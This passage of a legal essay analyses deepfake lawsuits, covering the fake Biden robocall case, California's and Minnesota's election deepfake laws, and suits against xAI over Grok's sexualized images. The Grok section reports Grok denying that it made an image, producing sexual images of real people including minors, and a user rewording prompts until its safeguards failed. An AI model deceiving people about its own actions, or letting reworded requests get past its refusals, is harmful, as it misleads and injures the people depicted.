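The state disclosure statute comes closest to a labeling law, because it requires a notice and lets private individuals sue when the notice is missing. Even under that statute, McAuliffe relied on both the intrusion and the missing information. Like the retired teacher, the three voters saw through the fake, but the calls intruded on them at home, whereas he came across the clip while using a social platform.

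A voter who believed the call and stayed home would have been a better plaintiff for testing the value of a label. She would have lost her vote, a serious and concrete injury, and could have testified that an AI notice would have changed her mind. No such voter was among the plaintiffs. She would also have faced a difficulty the three voters didn't, since none of the four statutes required an AI notice.

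### The candidate who was only mentioned

The companies' best precedent on the state claims was a decision by New Hampshire's highest court about a recorded message made without AI. In 2010 William O'Brien, a Republican running for re-election to the state House of Representatives, was also seeking write-in votes in the Democratic primary. The day before the vote, the state Democratic Party sent a recorded message to 394 households. In it, the party's chairman, Ray Buckley, said that O'Brien had asked to join the Democratic ticket and that the party expected him to support President Obama, national health care reform and gay marriage. O'Brien complained to the attorney general that the message did not disclose who had paid for it. The party paid $5,000 without admitting a violation.

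O'Brien then sued for $1,182,000, which was $1,000 for each of the 394 calls, tripled. He had won the Republican primary and the general election, and he claimed no injury apart from being the subject of an unlawful call. Justice Bassett (2014), in *William L. O'Brien v. New Hampshire Democratic Party & a.*, held for a unanimous court that this was not enough, because a plaintiff must show both a violation and an injury that it caused. O'Brien had argued that the fixed sum of $1,000 made further proof unnecessary. Bassett replied that O'Brien was confusing damages with injury. Under a statute that fixes damages, a plaintiff doesn't have to prove how much he lost, but he must still prove that he was harmed.

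McAuliffe easily distinguished the case because O'Brien never received the call, whereas the three voters did and described how it had affected their evening.

Another part of Bassett's opinion is more troublesome for labeling suits. O'Brien had submitted a statement from Sandra Kent, a voter who had received the message and found it confusing. Bassett noted that Kent was confused because a Republican appeared to be joining the Democratic ticket. Knowing who paid for the call would not have cleared that up, so the missing disclosure had not caused her confusion. For a deepfake, the same test is whether a label would have corrected the listener's particular false belief. An AI label is more likely to pass than a payment disclosure, since it directly addresses whether Biden really spoke. But a listener who learns that the voice is synthetic may still believe that she can't vote in November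 if she votes in the primary.

The decision is also discouraging for people depicted in fakes. Bassett left open whether a candidate who had suffered harm could sue under the statute, called the law on this point arguably unclear, and invited the legislature to clarify it. Neither Biden nor Sullivan joined the suit against Kramer. Sullivan would have had a stronger claim than O'Brien if strangers had called her private number to complain, because those calls would have harmed her personally and the misuse of her number was the violation.

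### Why the League's own standing was a close call

An organization can sue in federal court over injuries to its members or to itself, and the League relied on injuries to itself. Its national office had created a new alert about deceptive calls, changed its voter-information website and trained staff to track fakes. The New Hampshire branch was planning changes that would require several hundred dollars and extra volunteer hours.

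Two Supreme Court decisions support opposite answers on whether such costs count. Besides the two testers' claims, *Havens* involved HOME, a nonprofit that counseled people looking for housing. The realty company had lied to HOME's Black employees about vacancies. The justices held that if those lies had impaired the counseling, HOME had suffered an injury that was far more than a setback to its ideals.

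In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical associations challenged the Food and Drug Administration's relaxed rules for mepifristone, a drug used in abortions. They had paid for studies, petitions and public education at the expense of other priorities, and argued that this counted as an injury under *Havens*. The Supreme Court disagreed, calling *Havens* "an unusual case" and holding that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to oppose something. It compared HOME, the organization that sued in *Havens*, to a shop suing a manufacturer for sending it defective goods.

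Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc, who handled part of the case and made recommendations to McAuliffe, thought the League was in the same position as the medical associations. In September 2024 she concluded that it had shown only a diversion of resources and had not claimed that the calls thwarted its mission. She read *Havens* as covering, for example, an organization that receives false information and therefore cannot advise people accurately, whereas the League knew the truth and could tell it to anyone who asked.

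McAuliffe found that the League had standing, though he called it "a much closer call" than the voters' standing. He gave two main reasons. First, the medical associations had been attacking a government policy they disliked, while the League was suing private parties over unlawful conduct. Second, the calls had interfered directly with the League's core work, which includes fighting voter suppression and advising people about voting. The League had to spend money telling voters that the calls' claim about November was false.

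The second reason is stronger. As McAuliffe pointed out, the justices in *Alliance* were worried about suits against government policy, but the rule against spending one's way into standing is not worded to cover only those suits. The false message did reach the people the League counsels, but nobody had lied to the League itself, which leaves Saint-Marc's comparison with HOME largely unanswered. McAuliffe was also ruling on a motion to dismiss, where a judge accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so he did not have to decide whether the League could prove them. He never resolved whether the League had standing under the state statutes, because one plaintiff with standing is enough for each claim.

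If other judges follow McAuliffe, the hospital in the cardiologist's case has a reasonable argument, because the clip pulled its staff away from their ordinary work and the hospital is not an advocacy group that sought out the dispute. A nonprofit that exists to expose deepfakes has a weaker argument, because debunking the clip is its ordinary work and *Alliance* is directed at organizations that count their own advocacy as a loss.

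### An injunction refused, then one granted

The plaintiffs asked for a nationwide preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, to stop the defendants before the November 2024 election. The order would have barred AI-generated robocalls impersonating anyone without written consent, calls with falsified origins, and any mass communication that broke state or federal law.

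Someone who wants an injunction must show a likely future injury. Saint-Marc reasoned that voters who had recognized one fake and knew that others were possible would probably not be harmed by the next. She also doubted that there would be another, because Kramer was under indictment, Life had cut ties with him, and no evidence had emerged of fake calls before New Hampshire's state primary that September. She concluded that no plaintiff had standing to seek an injunction.

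The district court's second *Order*, which McAuliffe issued on March 27, 2025, a day after the standing ruling, rejected her view of the League's standing. He found that the complaint "plausibly (if barely)" supported standing for all the plaintiffs. He still denied the injunction for her other two reasons. The plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot remedy, and their proposed injunction was too vague. It did not define "AI-generated" or "spoofed," and one paragraph simply required the defendants to obey the law.

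In October 2025 Saint-Marc recommended a permanent injunction against Kramer alone. He had defaulted by then, so she could treat the complaint's allegations as true, and she was no longer persuaded that he would stop. The FCC had found that he "acted without remorse." The injunction proposed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) would bar him from running robocall campaigns that intimidate voters, falsifying caller ID on election calls, and sending prerecorded political messages without naming their sponsors. It would also bar him from using automated dialing for election calls that carry a convincingly manipulated recording of someone, unless that person has agreed. None of these terms requires an AI notice.

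### How three voters came to $7,500 each

McAuliffe (2025) approved the recommendation on November 20, 2025, noting in a brief *Order* that nobody had objected. Each voter's award came from three of the four statutes.

| Statute | What was unlawful | Basic award | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Attempt to intimidate voters | None | None |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Prerecorded call to a home line | $500 | $1,500 |
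| RSA 664:14-a | No disclosure of sponsor or payer | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| RSA 664:14-b | False origin of the call | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Total | | $2,500 | $7,500 |

All of this was statutory damages, and the tripling depended on Kramer's state of mind. The telephone act allows a court to award up to three times the basic sum for a willful or knowing violation, while the New Hampshire statutes require at least double. A willful violator therefore owed each voter between $4,500 and $7,500, and Saint-Marc chose the maximum. Her main evidence of willfulness was the FCC's investigation, so the private plaintiffs benefited from work a public agency had done.

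The three voters sued only for themselves and won a total of $22,500, or $7,500 each. If each of the 9,581 calls had reached a different household, and one person in each had sued and won $7,500, Kramer would have owed about $72 million.

The judgment is a weak precedent because no one argued Kramer's side. Saint-Marc assumed, without deciding, that private persons can sue under section 11(b). She noted that a federal court in Alabama had held in 2025 that they cannot, and one in Washington State had held in 2023 that they can. The Justice Department had supported the plaintiffs' right to sue in 2024, according to the League of Women Voters. The Supreme Court's *FS Credit* decision has since weakened the case for that right, because section 11(b) is worded as a prohibition rather than as a right of voters. The voters would have been awarded the same amount without the section 11(b) claim,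 but the ruling would not have covered attempts to deceive people out of voting.

### Who paid

Kramer said he would not pay. According to Insurance Journal (2025), he told reporters by email that he had ignored the suit because "I was already acquitted on 22 counts," and he called it a publicity stunt. New Hampshire prosecutors had charged him in May 2024 with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanor counts of impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025. An acquittal does not defeat a civil claim under different statutes, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while a civil plaintiff need only show that the claim is more likely true than not.

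He has also refused to pay the FCC's $6 million penalty, which is much larger than the damages. The FCC penalized him for transmitting false caller ID information with intent to defraud and cause harm, not for cloning a voice or failing to disclose it. Lingo, which had vouched for the false number without verifying it, faced a proposed $2 million penalty and settled with the FCC for $1 million and a compliance plan.

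The companies paid the voters nothing under the public terms of their settlements. The League of Women Voters' *Joint Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice* (2025) ended the claims against Lingo, with no costs or fees to either side. Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted the court's *Consent Judgment* (2025) two months later. They acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters" and agreed to obtain a signed statement for every caller ID, have an employee listen to each recording before it goes out, and drop clients who send deceptive calls. Like the injunction against Kramer, these terms do not require anyone to tell the people called that a voice is synthetic. They could still prevent more harm than a judgment that Kramer ignores, because a consultant with a cloned voice needs somebody to place ten thousand calls.

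The telephone act's protection could shrink. In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political organizations make unsolicited calls to cellphones with artificial or prerecorded voices, including AI voices. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that the group called the present rules outdated and a restriction on free speech. Ana Gomez, the only Democrat among the three sitting commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." The FCC sought public comment, but Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters there were "zero plans" to act on the request. Under a waiver, the rules for political calls to cellphones would be roughly those that already apply to landlines. People who received a call like the fake Biden one would then have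 to object to something other than the lack of consent, as the New Hampshire voters did with the use of Kathy Sullivan's phone number.

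## California's election deepfake law: a right to sue for every recipient

The New Hampshire voters won without any law that required an AI label. In September 2024 California tried a more direct approach with AB 2839, which let anyone who saw or heard an election deepfake sue the person who distributed it, even if the fake had not fooled them. No American legislature has made a clearer attempt to give ordinary viewers a claim. A federal judge blocked almost all of the statute two weeks later and held it unconstitutional in 2025, partly because so many people could sue.

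### What the statute prohibited and who could sue

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) prohibited distributing "materially deceptive content" in election advertisements and other public messages about elections. The term covered audio and images intentionally created or altered digitally so that a reasonable person would take them for an authentic record. Minor edits, such as brightening a photograph, did not count.

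The law banned distributing a fake of a candidate if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also banned distributing fakes of elections officials, elected officials and voting equipment that were reasonably likely to undermine confidence in a result. The ban covered only distributors who acted with malice, meaning they knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. It applied for 120 days before any California election and, for fakes of elections officials and voting equipment, for 60 days afterward.

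Candidates could distribute fakes of themselves if they added a visible label, such as "This video has been manipulated." Satire and parody needed a longer label that added "for purposes of satire or parody." In a video, the label had to stay on the screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. In an audio recording, a voice had to read it at the start, at the end and at least every two minutes. News organizations could show a deepfake if they made clear that it was not accurate. The statute provided no label that would make any other deepfake lawful.

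AB 2839 let recipients of election deepfakes sue, along with candidates and committees in the election and elections officials. An earlier California law had let candidates sue over election fakes that used their voice or likeness. AB 2839 defined a recipient to include anyone who "views, hears, or otherwise perceives" the content. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) described the law as letting "any person" sue, which is nearly accurate for a video that millions of people see.

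Plaintiffs could seek damages for distress, lost reputation or financial losses, but unlike the New Hampshire laws, the statute set no fixed sum, so a recipient who had seen through a fake would have had little to collect. He could still seek an injunction against distributing it, and if he won, the distributor had to pay his legal fees. In a suit for damages, the losing side paid the winner's legal fees, so suing on a weak claim was risky. Plaintiffs also had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

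### The Kamala Harris parody

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan," put a fake campaign ad on X and YouTube in which an AI imitation of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls titled the video "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY," but Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared it without mentioning that it was a parody, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in such an ad should be illegal.

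Newsom signed AB 2839 on September 17, and Kohls sued the same day. The bill is older than Kohls's Harris video, although the judge described the statute as a response to videos like it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 2839* (2024), accompanied a hearing on July 2. The video may still have influenced the final text. Legislators worked with Newsom's office to replace an exception for satire and parody with the labeling rule, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

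California did not dispute that Kohls had standing. A speaker who faces a credible threat of enforcement can challenge a law before anyone enforces it against him, so Kohls could establish standing more easily than most of his viewers could have in federal court.

### Why the ban violated the First Amendment

Judge John A. Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued a preliminary injunction on October 2, 2024. In his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), he called most of the statute "a hammer instead of a scalpel." The state did not appeal. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and another humorist, Kelly Chang Rickert, later joined the case, and Mendez issued his final ruling on August 29, 2025.

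A law that restricts speech because of its subject must usually pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. AB 2839 applied only to speech about elections. It also treated viewpoints differently, because it could prohibit a deepfake that made a candidate look foolish but not one that made her look heroic.

California replied that lies about elections injure voters. It relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won military medals but left room to punish lies that cause a legally recognized harm, as fraud does. The state's expert said political deepfakes can change how people vote, lead some not to vote, and reduce trust in election results.

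In the district court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), Mendez accepted that this gave the state a compelling interest and cited the fake Biden call as an example. He rejected the argument that AB 2839 resembled a fraud law, because it did not require anyone to rely on the lie or be injured by it.

That distinction seems right for the Harris video. The expert's evidence was about voters in general, but a recipient could sue without having believed the video. The state's argument is much stronger for a fake that gives the wrong election date, because a voter who believes it can lose her vote. Mendez agreed that a narrower law might survive if it covered demonstrably false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or false speech that actually caused voter interference, coercion or intimidation. He cited the legal scholar Eugene Volokh,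 who thinks restrictions on lies about election procedures might be acceptable but lies about campaigns and government officials should be immune from liability.

Mendez also thought the state had better options than a ban, including education campaigns, fact-checking and existing law on defamation and privacy. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, a feature on X that lets users attach corrections to posts. The state's expert answered that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counteract them. But strict scrutiny required California to prove that the alternatives would fail, and Mendez found that it had not.

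Mendez also held that the statute was too vague, because people will disagree about what harms a candidate's prospects. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and offend everyone else. When he asked the state's lawyer whether the Harris video itself broke the law, the lawyer took no position.

### The "almost boundless" group of plaintiffs

Mendez considered the number of people who could sue the most significant way AB 2839 went beyond older laws such as defamation. Only people harmed by a statement can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let any recipient sue, even over a repost. In Mendez's view, this allowed almost anyone to act as "a censorship czar." He cited *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014), in which the Supreme Court worried that political opponents would file malicious complaints under an Ohio ban on false campaign statements.

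He gave little weight to the statute's malice requirement, its higher standard of proof and the risk of paying the other side's legal fees. These safeguards would have discouraged many weak claims for damages, but the rules on injunctions support his concern. A recipient who wanted only an injunction did not have to show any loss, and the statute did not promise the distributor legal fees if the recipient lost. A satirist who faced several such suits a month before an election might well take the video down, even if he expected to win.

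Mendez suggested limiting the right to sue to candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech. This would bring the statute closer to defamation law and leave recipients unable to sue.

His final injunction is narrower than the one from 2024, which barred the state from enforcing nearly all of the statute against anyone. The 2025 order protects only the named plaintiffs and binds only state officials and people acting with them. A private recipient could therefore still try to sue another satirist in a California court, since state courts do not have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of the Constitution. The satirist would raise the same objections and probably win. Legislators had begun to reconsider the statute before the ruling, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 502* (2025) analyzes a bill to narrow it.

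### Why the parody label failed

A legislature that cannot ban a deepfake might still be able to require a label on it. American courts review labeling requirements under different standards depending on the kind of speech.

The lenient standard comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility. Under this standard, a state may require a business to include purely factual and uncontroversial information in its advertising, as long as the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

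Outside commercial speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that require a speaker to make a statement, because the requirement changes what the speaker is saying. Some rules on disclosing campaign funding receive an intermediate standard called exacting scrutiny, and California asked Judge Mendez to use it. He refused in 2025 because satire is a creative form and has little in common with campaign finance reports.

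Mendez had written in 2024 that the label would fail even under the more lenient standards because of its size. The lettering had to match the largest text in the video, so on Kohls's video the label would have covered the whole frame. In a 2019 case about warnings on soda advertisements in San Francisco, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had rejected a label that took up 20% of the advertisement. Mendez concluded that a mandatory label on parody "would kill the joke."

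This is less persuasive for a small label, since Kohls had put the word "PARODY" in his own title. But removing the size rule would not have saved the statute, because Mendez reasoned that the remaining law would require labels on satire and on candidates' fakes of themselves but not on more harmful fakes intended to deceive. In 2024 he let the spoken label for audio recordings stand, calling it reasonable on its face, but in 2025 he struck it down because it applied only to candidates who portrayed themselves. He never had to decide whether a state could require a small label on every election deepfake.

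Kohls's lawyers, in a court filing by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), note that his parody label was in the video's title, not in the video itself. The label therefore disappeared when Musk shared the video. California had a good reason to want the label on the screen, where it would survive reposting, but a label there also interferes most with the speaker's work.

The cardiologist's clip would probably be easier to regulate because it advertises a product. "AI-generated" is a factual statement that corrects a likely misunderstanding, so a court would probably apply the *Zauderer* standard to a modest label. The limits of that standard are still in dispute. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether companies' climate reports count as factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures. The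 AI company xAI has also challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose what they train their models on. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court refused to block that law and that the state is defending the decision on appeal.

### The platform law and Section 230

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 2655, on the same day as AB 2839. It required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report and to label some others, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. X and the video platform Rumble challenged it.

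Mendez ruled for them on August 5, 2025, holding that Section 230 overrides the law, and did not decide whether it violated the First Amendment. Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) quotes him as telling the lawyers, "No parts of AB 2655 can be salvaged." The district court's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) protects only X and Rumble, but the state then promised not to enforce the law against any other online service. Under the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), that promise ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment.

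On this reasoning, a state could not make a platform label its users' deepfakes even if the Constitution allowed the state to require labels from the users themselves. One could object that a platform that omits a label is responsible for its own silence, not for the user's post. That objection is harder to make when the law requires platforms to remove posts.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025, and both sides filed briefs between January and March 2026. X's lawyers at Cahill (2026) argue that AB 2655 interferes with editorial decisions that Section 230 leaves to platforms. The Babylon Bee, Rumble and Kohls add that it violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. These briefs concern AB 2655, the platform law, so a victory for the state would not by itself revive recipients' right to sue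 under AB 2839.

### Minnesota's narrower law

Minnesota's election deepfake law, from 2023, is a criminal statute. It covers anyone who distributes a deepfake without the depicted person's consent in the 90 days before an election, or in certain other periods. To be guilty, the distributor must know, or have good reason to know, that the content is a deepfake, and must intend to injure a candidate or influence the result. Prosecutors, the depicted person and injured candidates can ask for an injunction, but ordinary viewers cannot.

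Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Minnesota, ruled against them in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2026). Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that Kohls had no standing because he labels his videos as parody, and a reasonable person would not take a labeled parody for real. Franson did have standing because her repost carried no label. But she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for a preliminary injunction against a law she had voted for, so the court refused it without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

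California told Mendez in 2024 that a voter could have concluded the video was real, while Minnesota's officials argued that no reasonable person would believe the same video, even without a label. The Eighth Circuit disagreed with them, noting evidence that a sitting governor and senator had thought it realistic.

Kohls's title warned viewers, and that was enough to keep Minnesota's law from applying to his video because the statute does not prescribe a label's wording or size. California's law required a specific sentence on the screen. Minnesota's approach protects the person who added the label but does nothing for people who see a copy without it.

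X has also sued over the Minnesota law. In December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino held that the company lacked standing to argue that Section 230 overrides the law. X had not shown that it distributes deepfakes with the intent to influence elections, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. She did not address X's First Amendment claim. After the Eighth Circuit refused to rehear Kohls's case, the case was on hold for possible coordination with X's, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

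Minnesota's law may still fail. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new election deepfake law.

### A safer law that protects fewer viewers

The First Amendment, unlike the concrete-injury rule in *TransUnion*, applies in state courts. So even if a state lets every recipient sue in its own courts, a satirist can still argue, as Kohls did, that the law punishes speech that has harmed nobody.

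California could rewrite AB 2839 along the lines Mendez suggested, so that it covers only false speech that actually interferes with voting. A woman who stayed home because a deepfake of an elections official gave her the wrong date would then have a good claim. A man who changed his vote because he believed the Harris video would probably have none. Although he was deceived, a court would have to decide how much a false statement about a candidate had influenced his choice, and Mendez was unwilling to let the state police that kind of speech. Someone who laughed at the video and moved on would have no claim either. Most people who saw the video would be in one of the last two groups or would have already disliked Harris.

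A state could instead leave enforcement to prosecutors, as Minnesota mostly does. This would answer the complaint about unlimited plaintiffs, but it would give viewers no claim and let elected officials with an interest in the outcome make decisions about political truth.

The conflict is weaker outside politics, as in the cardiologist's case, and for depicted people, who can show that they were harmed themselves. A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought a Minnesota law aimed at AI-generated intimate images would be much easier to defend than California's restrictions on political speech.

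## The Grok images and cloned voices: suits by the people depicted

People depicted in deepfakes rarely need a labeling law to sue. They can bring claims that American courts have long recognized, such as defamation and violation of the right of publicity, and their injuries usually satisfy *TransUnion* easily. It is less certain whether they can hold the company whose AI made the fake liable, and how much a label would have helped them. The suits over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, raise both questions.

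### A photograph posted on X

On January 2, 2026, a woman in Denmark, South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. She woke the next day to find that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the image publicly. X had just begun letting all its users tag @grok in a post, ask for a change to a photo and get the result as a public reply.

She sued xAI as Jane Doe. Rios, Drake and Hannaway's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) gives her account. She reported the picture several times a day, and X took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. When she complained to Grok, she got replies denying that it had made the picture or could make pictures at all. She lost about five hours' pay dealing with it.

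Her lawyers say that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and they cite a New York Times review that put the share of sexualized images of women at 41% or more. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes an estimate of about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On January 8 xAI limited the feature to paying subscribers. A week later it announced that Grok would stop undressing real people in some places, but Doe's lawyers say these did not include the United States.

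KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that three more people have joined Doe's proposed class action. An Ohio plaintiff found at least six altered images of herself within two days. A New Jersey man posted a shirtless photo and found two altered images of himself. The fourth plaintiff is not alleged to use X, and nobody shared the altered images of her there. She learned in February that police had arrested her father, who she says used Grok to turn pictures of her as a minor into sexual ones.

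Two other suits are under way. Three Tennessee teenagers sued in March, saying that Grok had turned their photos into child sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*). Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Musk's children, had sued in January. Newsday reports that the images she is suing over include a photo of her at 14, fully dressed, that Grok altered to show her in a bikini.

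### Suing over the design of the chatbot

Doe brings eleven claims. Some are traditional privacy and reputation claims, while others treat Grok as a defective product. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe damages for an unsafe design when a safer one was feasible. Doe's lawyers list safeguards that they call standard in the industry: removing sexual material from the training data, blocking prompts that ask for deepfakes, and checking each finished image before anyone sees it. They also quote Grok's published operating instructions, which by default placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content."

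The theory has weaknesses. Product liability developed around defects such as faulty brakes and exploding bottles, and it mainly compensates physical injury. But Doe claims distress, damage to her reputation and lost time. xAI can also dispute whether a chatbot is a product.

Doe also claims a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Of her claims, this one comes closest to the complaint that deepfakes harm everyone. But a private person can usually sue over a public nuisance only if she suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, so Doe argues that the women in the pictures were specially affected. A woman who now hesitates to post photos because of Grok, but who does not appear in any of the pictures, would probably have no claim.

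### Whether Section 230 covers a company's own images

Section 230 covers only other people's content, so a court has to decide who made the picture of Doe. She supplied the photograph, another user supplied the request, and Grok generated the result and posted it from its own account. The statute treats anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of content as its provider, and that wording favors Doe. In Axios' *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026), Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, similarly says the immunity does not automatically apply when people make the images with the company's own AI tools. St. Clair's lawyers also describe Grok's output as xAI's own creation, according to The Verge.

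The best reply is that Grok is a neutral tool, like photo-editing software, and that the user who asks for the bikini creates the picture. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a roommate-matching site lost its protection for questions about sex and sexual orientation that it required users to answer, but kept it for an open box where users could write whatever they liked. Grok's users can also ask for whatever they like, but the site's users wrote the final text themselves. The tool argument is hard to win, though not hopeless, because a Grok user types only a few words and the system generates the details of the depicted woman's body.

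xAI has pressed a version of it in a suit against one of its own users. The Next Web's *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* reports xAI's account: Grok refused the user's requests for sexual images, and the user kept rewording them until the safeguards failed. That puts the blame on the person typing. It is a less convincing answer to Doe, who says that users only had to tag @grok and ask.

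In January, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) reported that American courts had yet to decide the creator-or-host question for generative AI, and none of the rulings in the Grok cases so far has decided it. The product claims may give plaintiffs a way around it. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued the maker of Snapchat over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not apply because the parents' complaint was about the company's design, not anything a user had posted. David Himelfarb, a Toronto lawyer, told Law.com that the old defense of merely hosting users' content "is falling apart," according to the ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?* (2026).

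### The rulings so far

xAI has fought mainly over where the cases should be heard, and when. X's terms of service send disputes to federal court in northern Texas, and xAI says that the three plaintiffs who use X each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice of the new terms. Their lawyers answer that xAI has not produced a screenshot of the sign-up screens. They add that the New Jersey man opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions.

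On September 28, 2026, a federal judge in California refused to move the class suit to Texas or to pause it, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The plaintiffs may also keep their names secret. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that the court found their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable. Anonymity matters to depicted people because a woman who must sue under her own name risks prompting strangers to look for the pictures.

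St. Clair's suit has gone less well. Her lawyers filed it in a New York state court on January 15, and xAI moved it to federal court almost immediately (C.A. Goldberg, *Filed*, 2026). The same day, xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that her New York suit broke its terms, and the San Mateo Daily Journal reports that the company is seeking money from her. The New York judge denied her request for an immediate order against xAI but told the company to explain why she should not get one (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal*, 2026). By July the judge had decided to transfer her case to Texas and had refused to delay the transfer while she asked an appeals court to stop it (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026).

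St. Clair has accused xAI of "jurisdictional bullying" in the company's suit against her, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In August, xAI asked the Texas court to let that suit continue (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). A person who has never had an X or Grok account has an advantage here because she has not agreed to any terms.

xAI has also lost two early rounds against Minnesota, which in May 2026 banned AI products that generate nudified images of people. The vote was 197 to 1. The company sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. A federal court refused to block the law on July 31 and again on September 4, noting that a company facing irreparable harm would not have waited nearly three months. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) points out that Judge Donovan Frank left the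 First Amendment question open. In an earlier filing, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) had argued that xAI was attacking the whole law at once and therefore had to show that its unconstitutional applications outweighed the constitutional ones. That is a demanding test, and it may let the ban survive even if a few applications of it are invalid.

### Four claims the cardiologist could bring

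A label affects different claims differently. Suppose the clip in which a fake cardiologist sells heart capsules had shown the words "AI-generated" from start to finish. Suppose also that the freelancer had made a second clip, with the same label, that shows her naked, and posted it for fun.

To prove defamation, she must show that the speaker made a false statement of fact about her to other people and was at least careless about its truth, and that the statement harmed her reputation. A public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. A video can convey a false statement without narration. The first clip implies that she recommends the capsules, and the second implies that she posed naked.

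A clear label probably defeats the defamation claim over the naked clip, because viewers would then know that the body is not hers. A label may not be enough on the advertisement. Companies pay people for permission to use AI versions of them, so a viewer could read "AI-generated" and still suppose that the doctor had agreed. A notice saying that she had nothing to do with the advertisement would solve this, but no company would pay for an advertisement that carried one.

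False light is a privacy claim. The person depicted must show that someone gave wide publicity to a false picture of her, that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the falsehood. She does not have to show harm to her reputation. A label weakens this claim about as much as it weakens defamation, because both depend on falsehood. Several states, including New York, Texas and Florida, do not recognize false light, and Doe's complaint does not include it.

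Appropriation means using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit without consent. The right of publicity is the commercial version, and many states have passed statutes protecting it. California's statute lets the plaintiff recover $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus the profits from the use. Here a label does not affect liability, because the supplement company used the cardiologist's face to sell capsules whether or not anyone believed she endorsed them. At most, the label reduces the damages, because fewer patients will leave her.

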